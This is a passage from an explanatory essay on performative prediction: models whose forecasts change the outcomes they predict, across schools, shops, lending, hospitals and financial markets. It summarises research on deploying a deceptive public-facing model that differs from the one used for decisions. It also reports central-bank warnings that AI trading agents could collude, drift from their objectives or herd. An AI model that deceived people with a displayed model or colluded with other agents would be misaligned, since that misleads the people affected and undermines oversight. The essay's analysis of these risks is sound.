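Jagadeesan and colleagues evaluate the search by its regret, the total extra error over all deployments compared with using the best model from the start. They prove that regret per deployment shrinks towards zero at a rate that depends mainly on how strongly the data react to the deployed model. The result holds however irregularly the error varies from one model to the next. If the data do not react, total regret grows only as the square root of the number of deployments.

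The search can be very slow when people react to the forecasts. Halving the remaining error takes about 8 times as many deployments if the problem has one effective dimension, and about 4,000 times as many if it has ten. The developer must also set an upper limit on ε, the strength of the reaction, at the start. If people react more strongly than this limit, the algorithm may discard the best model.

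### Fitting a model of the reaction

Developers can avoid most of these trials if they assume what form the reaction takes. The school could announce 0.3 to some randomly chosen students and 0.5 to others, and find that 35 per cent of the first group and 45 per cent of the second pass. If the reaction is linear, announcing f leads to a pass rate of 0.2 + 0.5f. The school can then calculate the error of every announcement, including zero, without telling any student that they will fail.

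Miller and colleagues apply this two-stage method to models with many parameters. They deploy randomly chosen models, fit a linear rule for how the data shift, and then find the model with the lowest risk under that rule. The data needed grow in proportion to d/Δ, where d is the number of parameters and Δ is the extra error the developer will accept. A search that uses only the errors of deployed models needs data in proportion to d²/Δ². With ten parameters and a Δ of 0.01, ignoring constants, the two-stage method needs 1,000 data points and the search needs 1,000,000.

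They then tried both methods on the loan simulator from the 2020 paper. The two-stage method converged after a few thousand samples, while the search without a model had not fully converged after a million. Both produced more accurate models than retraining did, even when the applicants' reaction was weak. But the applicants in the simulator shift their features in exactly the linear way that the two-stage method assumes, so this was an easy test for it.

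Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, asked what happens when the assumed form of the reaction is wrong. In one example, a coin's chance of heads is 0.5 + μθ + ηθ² when the forecast is θ, but the forecaster assumes a straight line, 0.5 + βθ. With μ at 0.1 and η at 0.3, the best-fitting β is 0.325, and the forecaster announces 0.96, which has an expected squared error of 0.117. Announcing 1 is optimal, with an error of 0.1, while the stable forecast that retraining would reach has an error of 0.194. Optimising with the wrong model therefore removes about four-fifths of the difference in error between the stable forecast and the optimum.

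Their theorem bounds the extra error at twice the sum of two terms. The first measures how wrong the assumed form is, and more data cannot reduce it. The second comes from limited data and shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the sample size. In their simulations, the method quickly levelled off at an error that reflected how wrong the form was, while the search without a model was still improving slowly. A rough model can therefore be the better choice when data are scarce.

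The guarantee is loose. If the model is completely wrong about how 5 per cent of people behave, and the loss is always between 0 and 1, the theorem allows an extra error of up to 0.2, which is nearly as large as all the errors in the exam example. Lin and Zrnic also warn that a coarse model may misrepresent particular demographic groups. The usual model of people gaming a score assumes that they are all perfectly rational and respond in the same way. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the optimal rule under that assumption burdens the people being scored more than the optimal rules under a broad range of other assumptions.

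Fitting a model of the reaction also requires data in which the forecasts varied for reasons unrelated to the people they were about. A bank's old records often lack this variation. If the score is a fixed, smooth function of income and debts, the bank can't tell whether borrowers defaulted because of their debts or because of the score. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two remedies. The bank can add some randomness to its scores, or it can issue them in coarse bands, so that nearly identical borrowers on either side of a boundary get different scores. Either way, it must record each prediction, the borrower's features and the outcome.

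### Learning and steering

A model can achieve low performative risk in two ways, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate them with a simple identity. Let φ be the model now in use and θ a possible replacement. Write Risk(θ, D(φ)) for the expected loss of θ on the data that φ produces. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The term before the bracket measures learning, which is how well the new model fits the world as it is. The term in the bracket measures steering, which is how much the loss changes because the new model changes the world.

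A school that now announces 0.4 is considering announcing zero. On its current results, zero would have an error of 0.4, compared with 0.24 for the present forecast. But the switch would also lower the pass rate from 40 to 20 per cent, which would cut the error from 0.4 to 0.2. The new forecast is a worse description of the students, and it has a lower error than the old one only because it makes more of them fail.

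The identity shows that a forecaster can benefit from steering people, but not whether real forecasters do so. A forecaster with little influence over people (little "performative power") can gain almost nothing by steering and has to rely on learning.

An institution can steer more effectively if it separates what it tells people from what it believes. The school could announce zero and correctly forecast 0.2 in private. Its private error would be 0.16, below that of any single forecast used for both purposes. Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2025) study this in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*. They treat risk as a function of two models, the one that people see and the one that makes the decisions. Ordinary performative risk is the case where the two are the same. For suitably curved losses, they prove that an institution can always do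 better by using two different models if its optimal single model isn't stable.

Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues give the example of an airline that shows one price on comparison sites and charges another when the customer books. In a simulation with 100 products, this earned the airline more than the best honest price. The simulation probably overstates the gain, because demand depends only on the advertised price, so no customer gives up on seeing the real one. The researchers allow for some resistance by adding a penalty that grows with the distance between the two models, which narrows the gap. But an institution that sets its own penalty can still profit from some deception, so they argue for regulation.

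### Replacing accuracy with a better goal

A school that lowers its forecasting error by discouraging its students has chosen the wrong goal. Supporters of optimisation can reply that the loss need not be a forecasting error. It can be a cost or a measure of welfare. Miller and colleagues suggest adding a term for the outcomes themselves, so that a lender, for example, looks for a model that both predicts defaults well and leads to few of them. They show that for a broad class of problems the loss remains bowl-shaped when this term is added.

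Suppose the school values each pass at w units of squared error. It now minimises 0.2 + 0.1f − w(0.2 + 0.5f). When w rises above 0.2, the best announcement jumps from 0 to 1, and 70 per cent of students pass. Retraining stays at 0.4 for any w, because it treats the pass rate as given.

The reply therefore works, but it is hard for the school to carry out. Somebody has to decide how much a pass is worth, and in this example a small change in that number reverses the policy. The school must also understand the reaction well enough to predict pass rates under announcements it has never made, and a mistake can now cause students to fail the exam rather than just make the school's forecasts less accurate.

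The new goal doesn't make the forecast true, either. The school tells everyone that they are certain to pass, and three in ten fail. Students will notice this after a year or two, but in the standard theory, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, people respond to every model as if it were the first one deployed. If students stopped listening and 20 per cent passed whatever the school said, announcing a probability of 1 would produce no extra passes and have an error of 0.8.

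The school could promise to publish only forecasts that come true, but then 0.4 would be the only forecast it could publish, and it would have nothing to optimise. A forecaster who made this promise would have a choice only when several different forecasts would each come true if published, as in a bank run.

The difficulty is much smaller for the airline deciding how many seats to hold back, or for a shop setting a price. Customers don't have to believe a price for it to work, and a shop that charges what it advertises can choose the most profitable price without saying anything false.

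## Forecasting the result of each possible action

A shop choosing a price needs a separate sales forecast for each price it might charge. Similarly, a government choosing a policy needs a forecast for each option. By the 1970s, many economists made these forecasts with large econometric models, which are systems of equations fitted to past data on spending, investment, wages and prices. The economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that such models could forecast the near future well and still be useless for comparing policies. The people in the data made their decisions expecting the old policy to continue. A new policy changes what they expect, so they spend and invest differently, and the fitted equations no longer hold. This argument is known as the Lucas critique.

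Retraining a model is not enough to forecast the result of each possible action. Lucas pointed out that forecasters already refitted their equations often, and shifted them up or down after a run of errors, which kept their short-term forecasts accurate. But refitting detects a change in the relation between variables only after it has happened. A government choosing between two policies needs to know beforehand how each would change that relation.

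One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit that refunds part of the price of new equipment. The leading estimates of its effect assumed that firms expected every change in the credit to last. But governments use such credits to bring investment forward in a slump, which works only if firms expect the credit to end. A firm that buys a machine under a temporary credit gets a discount that next year's buyers won't get. If the credit is permanent, next year's buyers get the discount too, which lowers the machine's resale value. Lucas assumed that capital costs 14 per cent a year and that equipment loses 15 per cent of its value each year. A credit that comes and goes from year to year would then increase the amount of equipment firms want by about seven times as much as a permanent credit would. For a credit that is typically off for five years and on for one, the ratio was about 4.5. He expected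 that allowing for more realistic delays in investment would reduce these figures somewhat.

Lucas's remedy was to estimate how people's behaviour depends on the policy, then forecast the result of each policy under consideration. These are conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if someone takes a particular action. He called the approach "entirely operational", but only for policies that follow a rule people know and understand.

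### A stock warning that disappears because it works

Suppose a model forecasts a 30 per cent risk that a shop will run out of an item next month. It learned this figure from a time when nobody ordered extra stock. The buyer now orders extra whenever the forecast risk is 15 per cent or more, and with the extra order only 5 per cent of such items run out.

The shop now retrains the model on recent outcomes alone. Items like this one ran out only 5 per cent of the time in that data, so the model rates them as safe and the warning stops. The buyer then stops ordering extra, and 30 per cent run out. The next retraining brings the warning back, and the cycle repeats. No single forecast is correct here, for the same reason as on the road where drivers all switched at one threshold. On average 17.5 per cent of these items run out, although the buyer could keep the rate at 5 per cent by always ordering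 extra.

Optimising the forecast for accuracy works better, but for a poor reason. Given how the buyer reacts, the forecast with the lowest squared error is 15 per cent, because that is the lowest figure that still triggers the order. This forecast keeps the shelves full, but it is three times the true risk. If the buyer raises the threshold to 20 per cent, a forecast of 15 per cent will no longer trigger the order.

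The shop can avoid both problems with two conditional forecasts of the risk of a shortage, 30 per cent without the extra order and 5 per cent with it. Both stay correct whatever the buyer does, and together they show how much the order reduces the risk. If a shortage costs the shop £200 and an extra order costs £20, the order prevents £50 of expected losses and is worth placing. Another item might have a risk of 30 per cent without the order and 28 per cent with it, perhaps because the supplier is short of stock. Ordering extra would then prevent only £4 of expected losses. If a model gave only the 30 per cent forecast for each item, the buyer couldn't tell which order was worth placing.

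### Learning conditional forecasts from records

The shop may already have the data it needs. Its records from before the model show how often such items ran out without an extra order, and its later records show how often they ran out with one. A model that takes the order as an input can learn both rates from the combined records, provided nothing else changed between the two periods. The shop must therefore log what the buyer did, as well as the forecasts, features and outcomes.

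A log can still mislead if the buyer acts on information missing from it. Suppose half the items are about to go on promotion. Without an extra order, 50 per cent of these run out, compared with 10 per cent of the others. With an extra order, the figures are 8 and 2 per cent. The average risks are still 30 per cent without an extra order and 5 per cent with one. But if the buyer knows about the promotions and orders extra only for those items, the log will show shortages for 8 per cent of items with an extra order and 10 per cent of items without. The extra order will seem to cut the risk by 2 points instead of 25. The shop can prevent this by making some decisions at random, since random choices do not depend on what the buyer knows.

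In lending, the forecast and the action can be almost the same thing, because a borrower's score sets the interest rate. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, therefore treat the past forecast itself as an input. They want to estimate

E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

This is the average outcome Y for people with features x if the lender gives them the forecast ŷ. The "do" means that the lender sets the forecast, so the formula describes what the forecast causes, not just what tends to accompany it. A lender who knows this quantity can evaluate a new scoring model before using it by substituting the model's scores for ŷ. The method assumes that forecasts can change people's outcomes but not their features, and that a model affects each person only through its forecast for them.

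Data identify an effect if only one value of the effect would be consistent with an unlimited amount of such data. As the last section noted, a lender's records generally don't identify the effect of its scores if those scores are a fixed, smooth function of people's features. Suppose that a borrower's chance of default is x + 0.5f per cent, where x depends on the borrower's debts and f is the score. The lender's model always sets f = 2x. A borrower with an x of 5 gets a score of 10, and 10 per cent of such borrowers default, so the model is stable. At least three explanations fit these records perfectly, but they imply different results for a lower score.

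| Explanation | Formula | Default rate at a score of 10 | Default rate at a score of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score causes half of the defaults (true) | x + 0.5f | 10% | 7.5% |
| The score has no effect | 2x | 10% | 10% |
| The score causes all of the defaults | f | 10% | 5% |

More data would not help, because every borrower with an x of 5 has a score of 10. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the lender can identify the effect with either remedy from the last section, random noise or coarse bands, and also with a sufficiently complicated scoring model:

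- With random noise in the scores, the records cover any new model whose scores each had some chance of occurring for the same borrower under the old one. This requires no assumption about the form of the reaction.
- A complicated scoring model works if it is more complicated than the direct effect of the features. If f = 2x + 0.1x², the default rate contains a curved part, 0.05x². Where debts alone have a straight-line effect, the curve must come from the score, and dividing 0.05 by 0.1 gives the score's effect, 0.5. The argument fails if the debts have a curved effect of their own.
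- With scores in bands, the lender compares borrowers just either side of a boundary. If the forecast affects some people more than others, this comparison gives its effect only near the boundary. The shop could compare items just above and below 15 per cent, but would learn little about an item with a 60 per cent risk. A study of dropout warnings in Wisconsin schools, discussed later, uses a similar comparison.

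Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested whether a new model predicts better when the old model's forecasts are included as an input, using income data from the US Census and simulated reactions to the forecasts. When the old model was linear and had no randomness, including its forecasts gave worse predictions than leaving them out, because the new model attributed the whole outcome to the forecast. When the forecasts were noisy or rounded, or the old model was more complicated, including them gave predictions as accurate as training on data from the new conditions. With 200,000 records, even a little noise was enough to achieve this. With 5,000 records, errors grew as the new model's forecasts moved further from the old ones. The researchers therefore recommend changing a model gradually, even when the effect of forecasts can be identified from the records.

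### One predictor for several goals

Conditional forecasts also let an organisation change its goal without collecting new data. Once the school in the last section knew how its students react to a forecast, it could calculate the best announcement for any value it put on a pass.

*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) generalises this idea. Its "performative omnipredictor" is a single model that estimates each person's chance of an outcome under each possible decision. Users choose a goal and take the decision that is best for it according to the model's estimates. For every goal in a given set, the results must be at most ε worse than those of the best decision rule in a given comparison class. The model can be inaccurate in other ways, which is useful because the true relation between decisions and outcomes may be too complicated to learn.

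Kim and Perdomo prove that such a model always exists. Its size depends on how complex the goals and rules are, not on how complex the true relation is. Halving the margin makes the model about four times as large. Ordinary supervised learning methods can find it from data with randomly assigned decisions. Unlike most earlier methods for finding an optimal model, this one works even if people react strongly or irregularly. But it covers only yes-or-no outcomes, and it doesn't account for people changing their features to get a better score.

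### Accurate medical models that harm patients

A hospital that uses a single forecast to choose treatments can harm patients while its model appears to improve. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to give it only to the patients who are likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with slow-growing tumours live longer, so they continue to get radiotherapy and the others do not. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so the hospital has taken it away from the patients it was helping.

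Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two groups are the same size. Among patients with slow-growing tumours, 60 per cent survive for six months with or without treatment. Among those with fast-growing tumours, 40 per cent survive with treatment and 20 per cent without. The new policy lowers overall survival from 50 to 40 per cent.

Researchers often judge a medical model by its AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. In this example the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the patients with the worse forecasts now do even worse. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working well.

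The formal result covers a simple case. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, it now treats only the group whose forecast is above a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if the hospital treats the patients with the best outlook, and the treatment harms neither group, the AUC cannot fall. This is true whether the model was accurate or inaccurate to begin with. They also work out what a change in AUC says about patients:

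| Patients treated under the model | Patients treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with the best outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Those with the best outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at highest risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at highest risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

For example, if doctors start giving a heart drug to high-risk patients, the drug may prevent so many heart attacks that the model can no longer distinguish these patients from low-risk ones, which lowers its AUC.

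In simulations, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects. A good AUC after deployment is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. The simulations used no patient data, so they do not show how common the problem is in real hospitals.

A calibration check would reveal the problem with the radiotherapy policy, because the model predicts 40 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20 per cent survive. But the stock warning would fail the same check, because it predicted shortages for 30 per cent of items and prevented most of them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has made no difference to outcomes. For each group, either the treatment stayed the same or changing it had no effect.

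That theorem concerns models that give one forecast per patient. Conditional forecasts can be calibrated in both periods and still change what doctors do. In this example, the forecasts for slow-growing tumours would be 60 per cent with or without radiotherapy, and those for fast-growing tumours would be 40 per cent with it and 20 per cent without it. A doctor could see from these forecasts that radiotherapy helps only patients with fast-growing tumours.

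### Actions that nobody takes

Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. Forecasters can get around this by comparing similar patients, but only if some were treated and others were not.

*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses coma patients whose doctors withdraw life support because of a forecast of poor recovery. Nobody can then learn whether the forecast was right. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) separates predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about, as with a patient who would have died anyway. The two cases look the same in the records, so doctors cannot learn from either.

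The missing evidence can also hide improvements in treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) considers a model used to decide who can receive ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The model rules out patients with less than a 10 per cent chance of survival. If ECMO improves enough to save some of these patients, the hospital will not find out, because it never gives them the treatment.

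Conditional forecasts cannot supply the missing evidence, but acting on a single forecast requires it just as much. A doctor who withdraws treatment because of a low survival forecast assumes that the treatment would not help. Asking for a forecast under each action makes that assumption visible. If no similar patient has received a treatment, the system should report that the result is unknown or give a wide range. A later section covers the separate problem of getting honest forecasts about actions that nobody will take.

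Rodemann and colleagues applied their theory to German employment records from 1975 to 2017 and found a related trade-off in the forecasts that job centres use to decide who gets training. As job centres assign more people to training, the theory gives a weaker guarantee of how well a model learned from those people will work for the whole population. The guarantee limits only the worst-case error, and actual errors may be much smaller.

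### What experiments cost

A shop can estimate the cost of an experiment. Suppose it gets 2,000 warnings a year and skips the extra order for 200 of them, chosen at random. It should expect 50 more shortages, costing £10,000 in total, but it saves £4,000 on orders. The shop therefore spends a net £6,000 to learn the risk of a shortage without an extra order to within about 6 percentage points. Retraining on outcomes alone would cost more, because a year with no warnings would cost the shop £60,000.

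The shop can experiment more cheaply by randomizing only where the right choice is unclear. At these prices, an extra order pays for itself if it cuts the risk by 10 percentage points. When the shop's best estimate of the cut is close to 10, ordering and not ordering cost about the same, so choosing at random loses almost nothing. Randomizing a little on every item is simpler, but it spends money on items for which the shop already knows what to do.

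Other organisations are less free to randomise their actions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulation keeps lenders from assigning interest rates at random. Hospitals can instead randomise which doctors get access to the model, a design called a cluster randomised trial, which van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend. If nobody yet knows whether the model helps, the hospital isn't knowingly giving either group of patients worse care. Such a trial measures whether access to the model improves outcomes, but it does not by itself give a forecast for each treatment.

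To build those forecasts, researchers need either large trials with detailed information about each patient, or records of everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Some questions will remain unanswered. For example, a hospital cannot randomly choose which coma patients to take off life support, and its records may never contain enough comparable patients who stayed on life support.

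### When everyone takes the same action

The shop's forecast of a 5 per cent risk with an extra order came from a time when few other shops ordered extra. Suppose the supplier has 100 spare cases and each extra order takes one. If 50 shops order extra, they all get a case and the forecast is correct. If 400 shops do, only a quarter get one. The average risk for a shop that orders is then a quarter of 5 per cent plus three-quarters of 30 per cent, or about 24 per cent. The order cuts the risk by 6 percentage points instead of 25, so at the earlier prices it is no longer worth placing.

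A small experiment would not reveal this. If 20 randomly chosen shops order extra and the rest do not, the supplier has plenty of stock and the trial supports the forecast of 5 per cent. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their method, which assumes that one person's forecast does not affect another person's outcome. If it does, changing one person's forecast can have a very different result from giving everybody a new model.

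The forecaster can add the behaviour of others to the condition. The system would then forecast a risk of 5 per cent if up to 100 shops order extra and 24 per cent if 400 do. The supplier or the software company could learn these figures by sending warnings to more shops in some regions than in others. Lucas's advice also applies, so the condition should be a rule that many people follow, not one person's isolated choice.

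A single shop can't run that experiment, and it usually doesn't know how many others are about to order. It may have two accurate forecasts for its own decision but not know which condition it is in. The supplier can see the orders as they arrive and ration or delay them before the stock runs out.

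## Limiting how many act alike and how fast

The supplier can deal with the problem by rationing extra orders, without changing any shop's forecast. Economists and regulators who study whole markets often argue that fixing individual models is the wrong approach. Here, each of the 400 shops had a sound forecast of what one extra order would do, and better forecasting software would not have changed how many of them ordered at once.

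### Why errors do not always cancel

A thousand forecasters might seem safer than one, because some will guess too high and others too low. But their errors cancel only as far as they are independent. Suppose N shops forecast demand, each with an error of variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they always match. The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by N². There are N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², so

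Var(average) = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

As N grows, (1 − ρ)/N shrinks to nothing but ρ stays. The variance therefore never falls below ρσ², however many forecasters there are.

| Forecasters | Variance with independent errors | Variance with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ² | σ² |
| 2 | 0.5σ² | 0.75σ² |
| 10 | 0.1σ² | 0.55σ² |
| 1,000 | 0.001σ² | 0.5005σ² |

With a correlation of 0.5, the average of a thousand forecasts is slightly worse than the average of two independent ones. In practice, some pairs of forecasters are more alike than others, but the formula still holds if ρ is the average correlation between pairs.

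The supplier has to meet the shops' combined orders. If a typical shop's order is wrong by 10 cases, the total for 1,000 shops is typically wrong by about 320 cases when the errors are independent, and by about 7,100 when their correlation is 0.5.

Better forecasts can make this worse. Suppose the shops' forecast errors have a correlation of 0.1 when each shop uses its own method. They then all switch to one better product, which cuts the variance of each shop's error by a fifth but raises the correlation to 0.5. The variance of the average error rises from 0.1σ² to 0.4σ², so the supplier faces a total error twice as large, even though every shop's forecast is more accurate.

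### A better algorithm with a worse result

The shops' switch to one product is an example of monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) proves that firms can freely choose a monoculture and all end up worse off. In the paper's model, two firms hire from the same group of candidates. Each can use its own recruiter or a more accurate algorithm that is also available to its rival. Recruiters make independent mistakes, but two firms that use the algorithm get the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

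In this invented example, three candidates are worth 10, 4 and 2 to whoever hires them. A recruiter ranks the best candidate last 40 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 20 per cent of the time. Both otherwise get the order right. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

| This firm uses | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiter | 6.36 | 6.08 |
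| The algorithm | 7.28 | 6.20 |

A firm gains by choosing the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both choose it and get 6.20, although they would have got 6.36 by keeping their recruiters. With two recruiters, the best candidate goes unhired only if both overlook them, which happens 16 per cent of the time. With the shared algorithm, the best candidate goes unhired 20 per cent of the time. The firms' combined result is best when only one of them uses the algorithm, but whichever firm gave it up would lose by doing so.

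Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen under a broad range of assumptions about how rankings go wrong. However good the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them jointly worse off. But shared algorithms are not always harmful. In this example, both firms would be better off with an algorithm that overlooked the best candidate less than 16 per cent of the time.

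### Sales that lead to more sales

The candidates in that model are worth the same whoever ranks them, but in a market, traders' reactions change what they are trying to predict. Danielsson and Shin's *Endogenous Risk* (2003) uses the term for the risk of shocks that a market itself creates or amplifies, as opposed to shocks from outside, such as a failed harvest.

In their main example, banks and funds estimate an asset's risk from its recent price swings and limit how much risk they hold. When the price falls sharply, measured risk rises and some funds exceed their limits. They sell to get back under them, which lowers the price further, raises measured risk again and forces more sales.

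The total fall depends on how much funds sell when the price drops and how far their sales lower it. Suppose each 1 per cent fall makes funds sell £40 million of the asset, and each £50 million of sales lowers the price by 1 per cent. Bad news that lowers the price by 1 per cent then causes a further fall of 0.8 per cent, then 0.64, and so on, for a total of 5 per cent. If only half the funds sold in this way, the total would be about 1.7 per cent. If funds sold more than £50 million for each 1 per cent fall, each fall would be bigger than the last until buyers stepped in or the funds had nothing left to sell.

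No fund in this example has made a mistake. Each fund's risk model correctly predicts bigger price swings, and selling is prudent for a fund that is too small to move the price alone. Retraining the models would only reinforce that prediction, because the recent data contain the swings that the funds' sales caused.

This can happen without AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes many government bond markets in which hedge funds borrow heavily and follow similar strategies. According to the Bank's market intelligence, some funds cut their borrowing in the second half of 2026, which helped lower the prices of French government bonds and raise their yields. The effect on other markets was limited. The Bank warns that in a severe crisis such selling could amplify price moves and spread losses to the banks that lend to these funds.

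### Predictions that fail when most people follow them

A fund that sells because others are selling helps to confirm its own forecast. The opposite happens when people want to avoid a crowd. The physicists Challet and Zhang studied this in 1997 with the Minority Game, in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*. Its rules are simple:

- An odd number of players each choose one of two sides, without talking to each other, and everyone on the less crowded side wins.
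- The players see only which side won in the last few rounds.
- At the start, each player receives a few strategies at random. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for every possible recent history.
- In each round, players use whichever of their strategies would have won most often so far.

If more than half the players act on a prediction that one side will win, that side loses. A smaller group can also be enough to make a prediction fail. Suppose 101 drivers choose between two roads, and by habit 70 take the coast road and 31 take the hill road. An app forecasts that the hill road will be emptier. If 19 drivers switch because of the forecast, the hill road has 50 cars and the coast road 51, so the forecast is still right. If one more driver switches, the hill road becomes the busier one and the forecast is wrong for all 20. A better traffic model would help only if it also predicted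 how many drivers would act on its forecast.

The game also gives some idea of how much variety is enough. In *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, and Phase Transitions*, Savit, Manuca and Riolo (1999) simulated it with different numbers of players and lengths of memory. Players with short memories have few distinct strategies to choose from, so many act alike and the two sides are much more uneven than if everyone had tossed a coin. With longer memories, the players divide more evenly than coin tosses would, even though nobody is trying to cooperate. With two strategies each, 101 players do best when they remember about five rounds. With even longer memories, the results move back towards those of coin tossing, so more variety is not always better.

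### Several learners at once

The players' strategies are fixed from the start, whereas developers keep updating their models. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) extended the theory of retraining to several learners who predict the same outcome and jointly influence it. They proved that the learners can settle on a stable and optimal result if they update cautiously enough. If they update too fast, the forecasts can become chaotic, which means that they never settle into a repeating pattern and that a tiny difference at the start leads to very different forecasts later.

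A simple version of the problem needs only three learners and the response functions used earlier. Suppose the outcome is

y = 100 − 0.5(f₁ + f₂ + f₃)

If two learners keep forecasting 40, the third faces the rule y = 60 − 0.5f, and republishing the last outcome brings its forecast to 40. Any developer who tested one learner in this way would conclude that retraining was safe. But if all three start at 36 and republish together, they face y = 100 − 1.5f, and the swings keep growing. (These straight-line rules produce only swings. Chaos requires a curved rule.)

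Moving only halfway to the latest outcome is enough to stabilize three learners, but not ten learners that each have the same influence. The safe speed depends on how many others are learning at the same time, which a single developer may not know.

The three learners can also settle if they take turns, with only one updating after each outcome. The outcomes then run 46, 41, 38.5, 37.3, 41.6, 41.3, 39.9 and approach 40. Under this rule, taking turns lets any number of learners settle, as long as each would settle alone. However, each learner waits longer between updates.

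### What two Bank of England officials fear

Central banks worry that AI trading agents will bring these problems together. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in her June speech *Agents of change* (2026) that agents which respond alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility when markets are under stress. She thought the danger would be greater if agents' objectives drifted from their original goals. In her view, regulators must now ask whether they can observe and contain the behaviour that firms' models produce, as well as whether each firm uses its models well.

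In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, had earlier described how a market might lose its variety. He imagined a trading algorithm that values assets better than people do. Investors move their money to whoever earns the most, so the algorithm's human rivals run out of capital and leave. Hall had seen this happen in the race to trade on economic data releases, where it no longer makes sense for people to compete with algorithms. Once firms agree on the best way to build such an algorithm, nobody has a financial reason to fund a different one. As more money follows one strategy, each firm must borrow more to earn the same return, which makes the market more sensitive to shocks.

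Hall compared this with the hedge fund LTCM, whose founders included Nobel laureates. Banks and other funds copied LTCM's methods in the 1990s, and LTCM nearly collapsed after Russia's financial crisis of 1998. Hall acknowledged that a market of algorithms might be as diverse as a market of people, and said it was his intuition that algorithms would be more correlated.

Hall described a second kind of algorithm, which forecasts what other traders will do. If it forecasts more selling, it will sell an asset that is already underpriced, pushing the price further below its proper value. This algorithm could amplify shocks even if no other firm used it.

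His warnings have since become more pressing. In October 2025 he told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time, according to Les Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By November 2026 he was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, expressed a similar worry about traders who rely on a small group of models with overlapping training data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

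These warnings are more about the future than the present. Breeden said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports on a survey that the Bank and another regulator published in October 2026. Of the firms that answered in full, 46 per cent had agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy. The Bank and other central banks are running simulated markets to find out which design features of agents lead to herding. A later section covers experiments that compare AI traders with people.

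### Four levers

Regulators and operators have four main ways to weaken a joint reaction.

Using different models makes forecasters' errors less correlated, which lowers the minimum their average error can reach. A regulator could limit how much of a market one software supplier serves, or a supplier could spread its clients over several models. It also helps if users of the same model follow different rules for acting on it. For example, if funds that share a risk model have different limits, they reach those limits at different prices, so fewer have to sell at the same time.

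Funds could stagger their sales over several days, so that fewer sell at once and buyers have time to arrive. In the earlier example, if the market could absorb £100 million of slower sales for each 1 per cent fall, the total fall would be about 1.7 per cent instead of 5. But whoever sells first gets the best price, so no fund will volunteer to go last.

Trading halts pause the loop. An exchange suspends trading after a large fall so that people can check the news and buyers can raise money. Breeden raised the possibility of market-wide controls that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a crash. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) note that agents may act too fast for controls such as kill switches to work. Hall wants each trading algorithm to have its own stop limits as well as a kill switch that people control.

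Shared information lets each participant take the others' actions into account. If the supplier with 100 spare cases shows a running count of extra orders, shops will stop ordering when the count reaches 100. But the count must be current. If the supplier publishes it only once a day, all 400 shops will see in the morning that nobody has ordered, and they will all order. A later section covers shared demand data, which serve a similar purpose in supply chains.

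Breeden also asked whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. For example, a trading agent might count the losses its sales cause others as a cost. But each trader, like the firms in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, would gain by leaving this restraint to its rivals, so it would probably have to be compulsory.

### Whether variety costs accuracy

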